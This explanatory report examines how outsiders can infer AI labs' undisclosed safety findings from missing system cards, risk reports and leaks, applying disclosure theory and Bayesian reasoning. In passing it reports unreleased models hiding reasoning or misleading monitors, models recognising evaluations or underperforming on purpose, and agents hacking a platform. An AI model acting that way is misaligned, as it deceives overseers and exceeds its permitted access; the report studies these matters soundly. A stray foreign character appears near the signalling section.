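# Inferring an AI lab's undisclosed safety findings from what it publishes and what it leaves out

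## What outsiders can see of an AI lab's safety work

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and publish part of what they learn. Outsiders who need the rest have to infer it from the reports a lab publishes, the reports they expected but did not get, and smaller events such as a postponed release or a researcher's resignation. Intelligence services have long studied foreign armies this way, and investors have studied companies. With AI labs the practice is only a few years old, and much of it takes place publicly, in newspapers, newsletters and social media posts.

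In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described such reports as standard in the industry; xAI did not answer questions about the missing one. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that other labs at least do something to assess safety before release and that xAI does not (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*). Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious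 help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons, but he gave no results.

The outsiders therefore knew for certain only that a document was missing, and they had two incompatible explanations for its absence. They wanted to know xAI's internal state. A lab's internal state is what it has tested, found, decided or failed to notice about the safety of its models, whether or not it has said so. The missing document was an omission, the absence of a statement, test result or document that an observer had reason to expect. An omission is useful only if it is also a signal, meaning something outsiders can observe that is more likely under one internal state than under another.

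### Who is watching, and for what

Rival labs are the most expert readers. They want to know how advanced a competitor's unreleased models are and whether the competitor takes the same precautions they do. This matters because some labs' own safety policies depend on what rivals do. Marks asked which evaluations xAI had run on Grok 4, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. But a rival can also gain from a damaging answer. Barak evidently found this awkward, since he wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok while working for a competitor.

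Reporters look for staff worries that management has not announced. Investors ask the narrower question of what "model misbehavior" means for whether the companies can scale, as Trevor Noren of the firm Sage Road Research put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). There are many more investors since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. (Hendrycks advised xAI in 2025, a possible conflict of interest when his newsletter criticises one of xAI's competitors.) Insurers need figures to price a new and possibly catastrophic risk, and some exclude harm from AI altogether, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

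Some independent evaluators try to find out whether a lab's safety claims hold by comparing it with other labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that eight companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, each reported for one model, which makes a gap in one lab's reporting easier to see.

Governments also want to see labs' safety work, and they can compel disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Developers must also file confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models in internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) review these duties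 in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* and warn that regulators may find it hard to verify developers' reports without access to the models.

A lab often has to write one text for several of these readers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. A lab may therefore include a reassuring sentence more because of who will read it than because of any test result.

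### What there is to read

Most of what outsiders can see comes from the labs themselves. Labs publish system cards for individual models and safety frameworks that state policy across models, and some also publish periodic risk reports. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in heavy use inside the company. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), one commentator took the absence of any commitment to an internal pause as a sign that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first. Anthropic's own explanation, which also fits the published facts, was that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not mean to release.

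Incident reports cover particular failures. On 21 July 2026, for instance, OpenAI stated that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). A newer kind of document is the prospectus, which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's ran to 335 pages, nearly a third of them on risks. The Hindustan Times, relying on Reuters' account of a leaked version, called its warning about existential risk extraordinary. The blogger thezvi read the full text after its publication and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both readings call for caution, since Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public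 commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

Outsiders can also see some of what labs do. Release dates are public, and labs sometimes explain them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Without such an explanation, a late release could reflect a worrying test result, a shortage of computing power or a request from a government. Job adverts are weaker evidence. A lab that advertises for a specialist in biological weapons presumably plans some work on the subject, but the advert doesn't show whether a finding prompted it.

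The remaining material comes from departing staff, interviews and leaks. When a safety researcher named Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his letter referred to the company only vaguely and gave no reason for leaving. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned later that year and was far more explicit, writing that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). In interviews, executives can say more than their companies' documents do, but they can also choose which questions to answer. Executives don't have that control over leaks, but the sources are anonymous. Two people told The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners.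 In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous ...*.

### Four internal states behind one silence

When an expected result is missing, at least four things may be true inside the lab:

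1. The lab did not test.
2. The lab tested and found nothing.
3. The lab tested, found something and withheld it.
4. Something happened and the lab does not know.

All four are plausible. Labs skip or shrink tests to meet deadlines. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a duty to publish may discourage a lab from looking too closely, since the lab cannot be made to disclose a problem it never found. A lab with a clean result may also just be late in publishing it. Google and OpenAI had both released models ahead of their system cards before xAI released Grok 4 without one.

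Labs can have good reasons to withhold safety findings. They leave out details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons because a reader could use them, and they keep trade secrets and unfixed security holes private. They may also want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell these motives apart.

A lab that does not fully know how safe its models are can publish everything it has and still leave its readers misinformed. Anthropic told prospective investors that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that abilities that emerge in training may go unnoticed until after release. In its August risk report, it wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

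The right response to a gap in a lab's safety report depends on the reason for the gap. Suppose an imaginary lab, Tarn, releases a model with a long system card that covers cyberattacks in detail and does not mention biological weapons. If Tarn never ran the biology tests, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and somebody should run them. An outside evaluator can start as soon as the model is on sale. If Tarn ran the tests and found nothing, a regulator who delays the model gains little, and a rival who copies imagined precautions wastes money. If Tarn found that the model gives real help to a would-be poisoner and left this out, customers already have access to a hazard. Only in this case would the headline "Tarn hides biology results" be correct. A demand for the test records is then urgent, and it will work because the records exist. But if a user has already talked the model past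 its safeguards and Tarn's monitoring missed it, the same demand will produce accurate records with nothing alarming in them, and the regulator will be wrongly reassured.

A lab can also be in several of these states at once, for example if it tests carefully for one danger and not at all for another. If Hendrycks' reply about Grok 4 was accurate, xAI had run at least some dangerous-capability evaluations, but outsiders could not tell from it which dangers the tests covered or what the results were.

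### How far a signal should move belief

The missing section on biology can shift an observer's belief about what happened at Tarn, but it cannot settle the question. Calculating the size of the shift starts with the base rate, which is how often something happens in general, before anyone looks at the particular case. Suppose that in one release out of five the lab has found something worrying about biology and withheld it. The base rate is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, meaning one release with a withheld finding for every four without one.

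The next step is to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose labs that are withholding a finding omit the biology section 60% of the time and print a bland one otherwise, while all other labs omit it 30% of the time. The ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 2 gives 2 to 4, which is 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 releases, 20 involve a withheld finding, and 12 of those lack the section. Of the other 80, 24 lack it. So 12 of the 36 releases without a biology section involve a withheld finding. The observer is right to become more suspicious of Tarn, but an accusation of concealment would still be wrong two times in three.

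The result depends on the starting probability. If only one release in a hundred involves a withheld finding, the same ratio of 2 raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. The result depends just as much on the 30%, the rate at which labs with nothing to hide behave in the same way. Observers are most likely to forget this figure, because a motive for concealment is easier to imagine than a dull reason for a gap. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the observer's estimate should not change. Ritter's remark about prospectuses suggests that much of their standard risk language is close to this case, since a company's lawyers would probably include it whatever the safety team had found.

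The ratio also depends on which hypothesis the observer is considering. A lab that ran no biology tests has no results to publish, so a missing section is very likely in that case and is stronger evidence for "did not test" than for "withheld". Several signals together can change an observer's belief substantially because their ratios multiply, but only if each signal adds new information. IBTimes UK and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* both carried the Axios story of November 2026, so they count as one signal.

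### What a model can do and what a lab knows

Outsiders can partly check inferences about a model once it is on the market. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without their developer's involvement, according to the list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Days after Grok 4's release, Marks pointed to examples of it searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, behaviour that xAI had not documented.

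Brundage and colleagues expect outside testing of AI systems to reveal less over time, for four reasons. Labs may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. They may publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals. As systems grow more complex, their final answers reveal less about how the systems reached them. And more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

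Other inferences concern what the lab knew and when. Experiments on the model cannot answer that directly, but they can rule out some explanations. If an outsider with an ordinary account finds a serious danger within an afternoon, it is hard to believe that the lab tested competently and found nothing. The lab may not have looked, may have used poor tests, or may have seen the danger and released the model anyway. Telling these apart requires records or testimony from inside the lab. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessment today relies on public information and public products, which rarely reveal whether "negative findings were softened or withheld".

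Even evaluators with inside access work under limits that affect their reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but each could redact information it had supplied, and could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of that information. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A company missing from a report produced on these terms may have declined to take part, withdrawn partway through, or never been invited.

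## What theory says silence should mean

The calculation about Tarn, the imaginary lab with no biology section in its system card, relied on guesses about how often labs leave a section out. Economists have tried to derive such rates from incentives instead. They ask when a seller who wants to look good would keep quiet, and what a sensible buyer should then conclude. Most of this work concerns consumer goods and company shares, so its assumptions need checking against how AI labs behave.

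The best-known result in disclosure theory is unraveling. Under certain conditions, buyers treat silence as the worst possible news, so every seller with anything better to report discloses it.

### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller cannot lie on the label but can leave it blank. A buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

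The argument also applies to a safety test. Suppose the test scores models from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all five scores are equally likely, and each lab wants outsiders to think as highly of its model as possible.

1. If every lab stays silent, outsiders expect the average score, which is 3. Labs with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing.
2. Once those labs publish, the silent ones have a 1, a 2 or a 3, and outsiders expect a 2. A lab with a 3 now gains by publishing.
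3. That leaves silent labs with a 1 or a 2, and outsiders expect 1.5. A lab with a 2 publishes.
4. Only labs with a 1 are still silent, and outsiders read silence as a 1.

A lab that can follow the reasoning publishes at once without going through these rounds, unless it has a 1, in which case it gains nothing either way. The same result holds on a finer scale. Smith gives the general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If labs stopped publishing below some threshold, a lab exactly at the threshold would have to be no better than the average of the labs below it, which is impossible unless the threshold is the bottom of the scale.

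Grossman's point about "at least six" applies to guarded wording too. If a lab writes only that its model scored below the danger threshold, a reader who accepts the theory should assume the score was just below it.

### Checking the assumptions

The argument holds only if outsiders know that the lab has the result, the lab cannot lie about it, and publishing has almost no downside for the lab. Outsiders must also be sceptical enough to follow the reasoning, and everyone must agree on which results are good.

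Outsiders often don't know whether a lab has a result. They didn't know whether xAI had tested Grok 4 until Hendrycks replied that it had run some tests, and then they had only his word. It is safer to assume a lab has a result if its safety framework commits it to particular tests, although labs under deadline pressure do cut tests short.

The assumption that disclosures are truthful holds for some kinds of safety claim but not others. Grossman limited his argument to statements that buyers can easily verify afterwards. A diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too imprecise to check. Outsiders can check a lab's score on a public test by rerunning the test on the released model, but "our safeguards are robust" is as vague as the doctor's claim. Results from secret test questions or unreleased models fall in between, because they are precise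 but outsiders cannot repeat them. Smith notes that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit can also keep disclosures honest, which is one reason to give a prospectus more weight than a blog post.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result as Grossman for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He stated that the result requires buyers to be able to verify each fact and also the claim "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card can't verify that claim, because nobody outside the lab has a list of the tests it ran.

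Milgrom also worked out a case closer to a system card, in which the salesman knows many facts but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable few, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. If Tarn ran twenty tests and had room to report five, and the weakest of the five scored 3 out of 5, a reader should assume that the other fifteen scored 3 or lower. This conclusion is much milder than "the worst possible", and it is probably more sensible for a long report with selected results.

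Audiences may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found in laboratory experiments that people were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. They also point out that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to. A lab that expects a trusting audience can hide middling results as well as bad ones.

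Finally, a lab's audiences disagree about what good news is. Strong performance in a hacking test may please investors and computer security customers but prompt a regulator to restrict the model. Smith describes work by Wagenhofer on a firm whose good news could provoke another party into harming it. In some equilibria (stable outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course), the firm discloses only moderate results. A lab's silence about hacking could then mean that its model is either very weak or very strong at it.

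### When outsiders do not know whether there is a result

Doubt about whether a lab has tested is enough to stop unraveling. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed investors who cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or knows something bad. These investors cannot simply assume the worst, and managers with bad news take advantage of this by staying silent.

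How much doubt remains depends on the probability p that the lab has a result. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A lab without a result cannot prove that it has none, so it stays silent. A lab with a result publishes it if the model's safety is above some threshold x and withholds it otherwise.

Silent labs then come in two groups. A share 1 − p of all labs have no result, and their models have an average quality of 1/2. A further share p·x have a result below x, and their models have an average quality of x/2. The average over all silent labs is

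[(1 − p)·(1/2) + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

Outsiders credit a silent lab with this average. A lab whose result is exactly x must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so the average must equal x. Multiplying out gives

p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The same condition follows from the general version in *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides that uses p for the opposite probability, that the manager knows nothing. In this report's notation, the share of labs that are silent is √(1 − p), and the share of silent labs that are hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − p).

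| Chance that a lab has a result (p) | Threshold for publishing (x) | Share of labs that stay silent | Share of silent labs hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The surer outsiders are that a lab tests, the more they can infer from its silence. At p = 0.5, out of 100 labs, 50 have no result and about 21 are hiding one. At p = 0.9, only 10 have no result and about 22 are hiding one. The number hiding a result barely changes, but far fewer labs are silent because they have no result.

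A careful reader usually cares more about whether a model is dangerous than about whether the lab hid a result. At p = 0.5, silence raises the probability that a model is among the least safe fifth from 20% to 28%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. At p = 0.9, silence raises it to 63%, a ratio of about 6.9.

These percentages assume that all levels of quality are equally likely. Smith sets an exercise with only three possible results (bad, middling and good), in which a lab withholds only a bad one. If 20% of models are bad and 20% are good, 17% of silent labs are hiding a result at p = 0.5 and 64% at p = 0.9. The share still rises with p, but the figure for p = 0.5 is much lower than the 29% in the table. The 29% is therefore not a measurement of AI labs, because it depends on the assumed distribution of quality.

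The analysis explains why a small piece of information about testing can matter so much. Hendrycks' statement about Grok 4 raised p, the probability that the lab had test results, for anyone who believed it. In theory, the lab's continued silence about those results should then have looked worse. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors may find out whether a firm has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the lower the threshold below which the firm withholds it. An auditor could therefore push a lab to publish the outcome of a biology test just by confirming that the lab had run it. California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework has a similar but weaker effect for the dangers that each framework names.

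A good reputation raises the threshold for publishing because, as Jiang notes, investors who expect better news to begin with give silence more benefit of the doubt. The theory does not predict that labs with safer models will publish more often. Smith shows that if quality follows a bell curve and the whole curve moves up, the threshold moves up by the same amount and the chance of publication stays the same. The threshold rises because outsiders who already know that a lab's models are safe expect better findings from it.

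The timing of a disclosure can show that a lab had been withholding a result. If investors learn bad news from elsewhere, and managers then disclose information showing that matters are less bad than feared, Jung and Kwon conclude that the managers had been withholding it. The same would apply to Tarn if an outsider reported that its model helps with poisons and, the next day, Tarn published its own milder test results from three months earlier. The results might reassure readers about the model, but they would also show that Tarn had withheld them.

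### When publishing has a cost

A lab may also withhold a result that everyone knows it has, because publishing would hurt the lab. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. In Smith's presentation of his model, disclosure costs a fixed amount c, so a firm discloses only if its quality is above some threshold. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of silent firms is half the threshold. A firm exactly at the threshold is indifferent between being valued at that average and being valued at its own quality minus c, so the threshold is 2c.

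If c is 0.1, the worst 20% of labs stay silent and outsiders put their average quality at 0.1. If c is 0.4, the worst 80% stay silent and their average is 0.4, not far below the overall average of 0.5. In the second example, every silent lab is withholding a result, but most of those results are unremarkable. Proving that Tarn had withheld its biology findings would therefore reveal little about whether they were alarming.

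Smith mentions a common criticism, that the theory assumes the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news. For AI labs that cost clearly varies, so what silence implies depends on which results have a high cost of disclosure.

Publishing a lab's worst results carries the greatest risk of misuse. A detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help the next person, while a report that the model was useless to them is harmless. A lab with a reassuring result therefore cannot cite misuse as a reason for silence, and the unraveling argument still applies to it. If misuse is the only reason for silence, silence still implies a bad result. Most of the hazard is also in the details, so a lab can publish the sentence "the model crossed our threshold for biological weapons" without the protocol, although outsiders then cannot check the claim.

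A lab may instead withhold its best results to protect trade secrets. Smith distinguishes news that helps only the firm from news that its competitors could also use. A lab gains by announcing a safety improvement if rivals cannot copy it. If the announcement would show rivals that a cheap training method works, the lab may prefer to keep the result private. Outsiders cannot infer anything bad about the model from silence kept for this reason.

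Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to disclose a risk or to stay silent about it. Jin and colleagues cite work by Marinovic and Varas in which a drug company may keep quiet about possible health risks because of litigation, and this may crowd out its good news as well. Smith notes that managers may also fear being sued for disclosing too late. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise disclosure or silence, so knowing only that lawyers were involved should not change an outsider's estimate much.

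*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the power to disclose can be harmful. It describes a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker who does not know which. Without further information, the attacker chooses a minor attack, and the defender receives a payoff of 2. The paper then gives the defender an AI adviser that can publicly prove the defender's strength. The adviser reveals a strong defender, which deters any attack and gives a payoff of 3. But the attacker then takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a payoff of −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Labs that publish proof of strong safeguards against misuse could expose silent labs to criminals in the same way.

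The adviser could avoid this by committing to silence before learning the defender's strength. A lab could similarly adopt a rule, before any testing, never to publish results on a certain subject. If outsiders trust the lab to follow the rule, its silence on the subject has a likelihood ratio of 1. An appeal to secrecy deserves much less trust if the lab first makes it after seeing the result.

Smith suggests how to choose between the two explanations of silence. Disclosure costs are the more likely reason when managers clearly have the information, as when firms redact contracts they must file. Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders can't tell whether a result exists yet, as in drug development. By the same reasoning, an observer of an AI lab with a long record of biology tests should ask how publishing would harm the lab. For a new lab with no such record, it is more useful to ask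 whether the lab tested at all.

Neither explanation accounts for all the bad news that firms volunteer. Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found voluntary disclosure theory could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may care about more than the short-term share price. AI labs volunteer bad news too. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026. A reader who applied the theory strictly would underestimate labs' candour and suspect too many silent labs of hiding bad news.

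### Reasons not to test, and not to start publishing

A lab decides what to test, so it has some choice over whether it holds a result, which the discussion so far has left out. Jin and colleagues cite Matthews and Postlewaite, who argued in 1985 that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. How strong this incentive is for a lab depends on whether it could keep a bad result to itself.

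In the earlier case of p = 0.5, outsiders credit a silent lab with a quality of 0.41. A lab that tests privately can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so outsiders credit it with 0.59 on average, and testing improves its reputation. If every lab must publish whatever it finds but is free not to test, outsiders know that a silent lab did not test, and they credit it with the average quality of 0.5. A lab that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it can no longer hide bad results. Testing then does nothing for its reputation on average, so any expense, delay or extra safeguards that would result become a reason not to test.

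This supports Charnock and colleagues' warning that a duty to publish may discourage labs from looking too closely. Requiring labs to test as well would prevent this. The arithmetic also leaves out the best reason for testing, which is that a lab may want to find a danger so it can fix it.

A lab can also choose how precisely to measure. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, finds that less precise measurement can reduce withholding, but without other complications, imprecision never makes the firm more valuable. If Tarn replaced a detailed biology score with a pass-or-fail result, it might publish more often while knowing less about its model.

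Even a lab with good news may hesitate to publish it. Jin and colleagues credit Grubb with the argument, made in 2011, that disclosing now makes silence harder to explain later. The table shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose outsiders think it equally likely that Tarn tests or does not, and Tarn has a result of 0.5. Publishing raises its standing from 0.41 to 0.5, a gain of 0.09, but also shows that Tarn tests. If p rises to 0.9 for its next model, staying silent about that model will leave Tarn's standing at 0.24 instead of 0.41, a loss of 0.17. Tarn does better to stay silent now if it thinks there is more than about an even chance that it will want to stay silent next time.

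A lab that has never published biology results may have had decent ones but not wanted to set a precedent. If a lab reported them for four models and then omits them for the fifth, it has much more to lose by staying silent, so observers should give that gap more weight.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Much of what labs say about safety is cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check, such as "safety is our highest priority". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that even cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing.

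Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1 as before, and a lab wants outsiders to believe its model is better than it is by a small amount, b. Outsiders would not believe an exact figure because they know the lab would inflate it, but they can still learn something if the lab chooses between two words, "poor" and "good". Let a be the quality at which the lab switches from "poor" to "good". Outsiders then estimate quality as a/2 when the lab says "poor" and (1 + a)/2 when it says "good". If the lab dislikes overshooting and undershooting its preferred estimate equally, then at quality a that estimate, a + b, must lie halfway between the two, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

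When b = 0.1, the lab honestly admits to "poor" for the bottom 30% of models. When b is 0.25 or more, there is no cutoff below which it would honestly say "poor", so outsiders learn nothing from either word. The same is true of a lab that only wants to look as safe as possible, so its reassurances should not change a reader's estimate.

A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking if what it suggests were false. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 account, as summarised by Milgrom, of higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. However much education costs, it works as a signal only if talented workers find it cheaper or easier than others do.

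Grossman analysed warranties for goods whose quality buyers cannot verify. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a guarantee against breakdowns can replace a description of quality. Suppose Tarn offers to compensate customers for damage caused by its model. It expects to pay $1 million if the model is safe and $10 million if it is not. If a reputation for safety is worth $5 million, only a lab that believes its model is safe will make the offer. If the reputation is worth $12 million, perhaps because the lab is about to sell shares, a lab that believes its model is unsafe will make the offer too, and customers can no longer use it to tell the two apart. No company could credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so customers can learn little from a warranty about the most serious risks.

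Grossman also pointed out that disclosure and signalling require buyers to know different things, which matters when there are few sellers. In Spence's signalling model, buyers need to know the statistical relationship between the signal and quality. Only a handful of labs build the most capable AI models, and outsiders seldom learn their true internal state, so nobody has good statistics on what a delayed release or a large safety team usually means. The unraveling argument requires only that outsiders understand the lab's motives.

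The value of these signals depends on the audience. Customers use the model every day, so they will soon notice if a claim about ordinary reliability is false, but they cannot check claims about rare disasters this way. Regulators can make a lab's statements more credible if they have the power to demand records and punish false claims. Recruits cannot verify promises about safety work until they join, but a lab that misled them then risks public resignations like David Robinson's from OpenAI. That makes a specific promise to recruits somewhat more informative than a general one to the public.

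Rivals have the expertise to judge how much a lab gives up by taking an action. They also have the most reason to distrust what the lab says, because it may want them to slow down or to believe that they have already lost. An action that hurts a lab with one audience may also help it with another. For example, a lab that holds back a powerful model loses sales, but it also advertises the model's strength to investors. Observers should subtract such gains when they estimate how much the lab gave up.

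The strength of a signal also depends on the terms of the action. Letting METR examine internal models would be a strong signal if a company with something to hide could expect exposure. But companies taking part in METR's 2026 report had the right to redact and to withdraw silently. This made taking part less risky for a company with bad safety findings, so it is weaker evidence that a参participant's findings were good.

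### Counting one signal several times

Treating dependent signals as independent can produce a large error. Suppose an insider complains to a reporter in 60% of the releases with a withheld finding and in 30% of the others, where the insider is mistaken or worried about something else. These are the same rates as for Tarn's missing biology section, so a newspaper report of a complaint also has a likelihood ratio of 2 and by itself raises the probability of concealment from 20% to 33%.

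Now suppose three newspapers carry the same insider's story. All three report whenever the insider complains and never otherwise, so the second and third reports add no evidence. The ratio is still 2 and the probability is still 33%. An observer who treats the reports as independent would multiply 2 by 2 by 2 and get 8, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1 and wrongly raises the probability to 67%.

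A ratio of 8 is right only if three insiders each decide independently whether to complain. All three would then complain in 21.6% of the cases with a withheld finding (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and in 2.7% of the others. Three complaints that copy one false alarm are more likely than three insiders separately raising the same false alarm.

Many real cases lie between these extremes. A second newspaper may repeat the first story and also find another insider, who had been talking to the first one. The weight of the second report depends on how much more likely it is under concealment than otherwise, given that the first has already appeared. If it is 1.5 times as likely, the two reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 3, and the probability of concealment is 43%.

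The same mistake is easier to make with omissions, because readers can't trace them to a source. Tarn's system card might arrive late and lack sections on biology and hacking. If the company rushed the release to meet a deadline, that could explain all three. An observer who multiplies three ratios would then be counting the deadline three times.

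## How well people read silence and guarded statements

The unraveling argument depends on readers treating silence as the worst possible news. Economists have tested that assumption in the laboratory and in cinemas. During the Second World War, analysts also drew conclusions from enemy propaganda and foreign journals, and historians could later check some of those conclusions.

### A game about unreported numbers

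Jin and colleagues recruited 324 people, most of them undergraduates, for a game in which concealment was the only possible reason for silence. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or leave the report blank. The receiver, who knew that any blank was deliberate, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, senders should report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should read every blank as a 1.

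Senders behaved roughly as predicted when they had high numbers, but they withheld more than half of their 2s. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the numbers that senders withheld.

| Secret number | Share that senders reported | Share of all blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 32% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 3% |

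A blank therefore raised the probability of a 1 from 20% to 51%, a likelihood ratio of about 4. That is a strong signal, but the undisclosed value was better than a 1 for almost half of the blanks.

Receivers guessed too high when they saw a blank. Those who kept the same role throughout and got no feedback between rounds guessed 2.24 on average, when the true average was 1.73. Those who switched roles at random, also without feedback, guessed 2.28 when the true average was 1.80. Both groups were about 0.5 too high on average, but always guessing 1, as the theory strictly implies, would have been 0.7 to 0.8 too low.

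When asked after the last round what receivers had guessed on average about silent senders, senders in fixed roles said 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Because receivers guessed above 2, a sender with a 2 gained by staying silent.

Receivers without feedback overestimated how often senders with mediocre numbers stayed silent. They thought senders had reported about 27% of their 2s, when the true figure was about 42%, so they took a blank as less damning than it was. A reader of Tarn's system card would make the same mistake by overestimating how often labs with nothing to hide omit the biology section.

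Several plausible remedies failed. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Swapping roles gave people experience of withholding numbers but did not help by itself. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number, but these subjects' guesses did not fall in five further rounds.

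Direct feedback did make guesses more accurate. One group learned the secret number after every round, whether or not the sender had reported it. Its average guess for a blank was 1.90 over the whole game and 1.50 in the last 15 rounds, close to the true average of 1.46. The senders in this group also reported more of their 2s, presumably because silence no longer benefited them as much.

Individuals vary widely around these averages. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was about silence and found most of them close to one extreme or the other. In the version published in 2021, they therefore conclude that "many" receivers were insufficiently sceptical. A lab that leaves out a result probably has a similar mix of readers, some who infer that the result was unfavourable and others who barely adjust for the omission.

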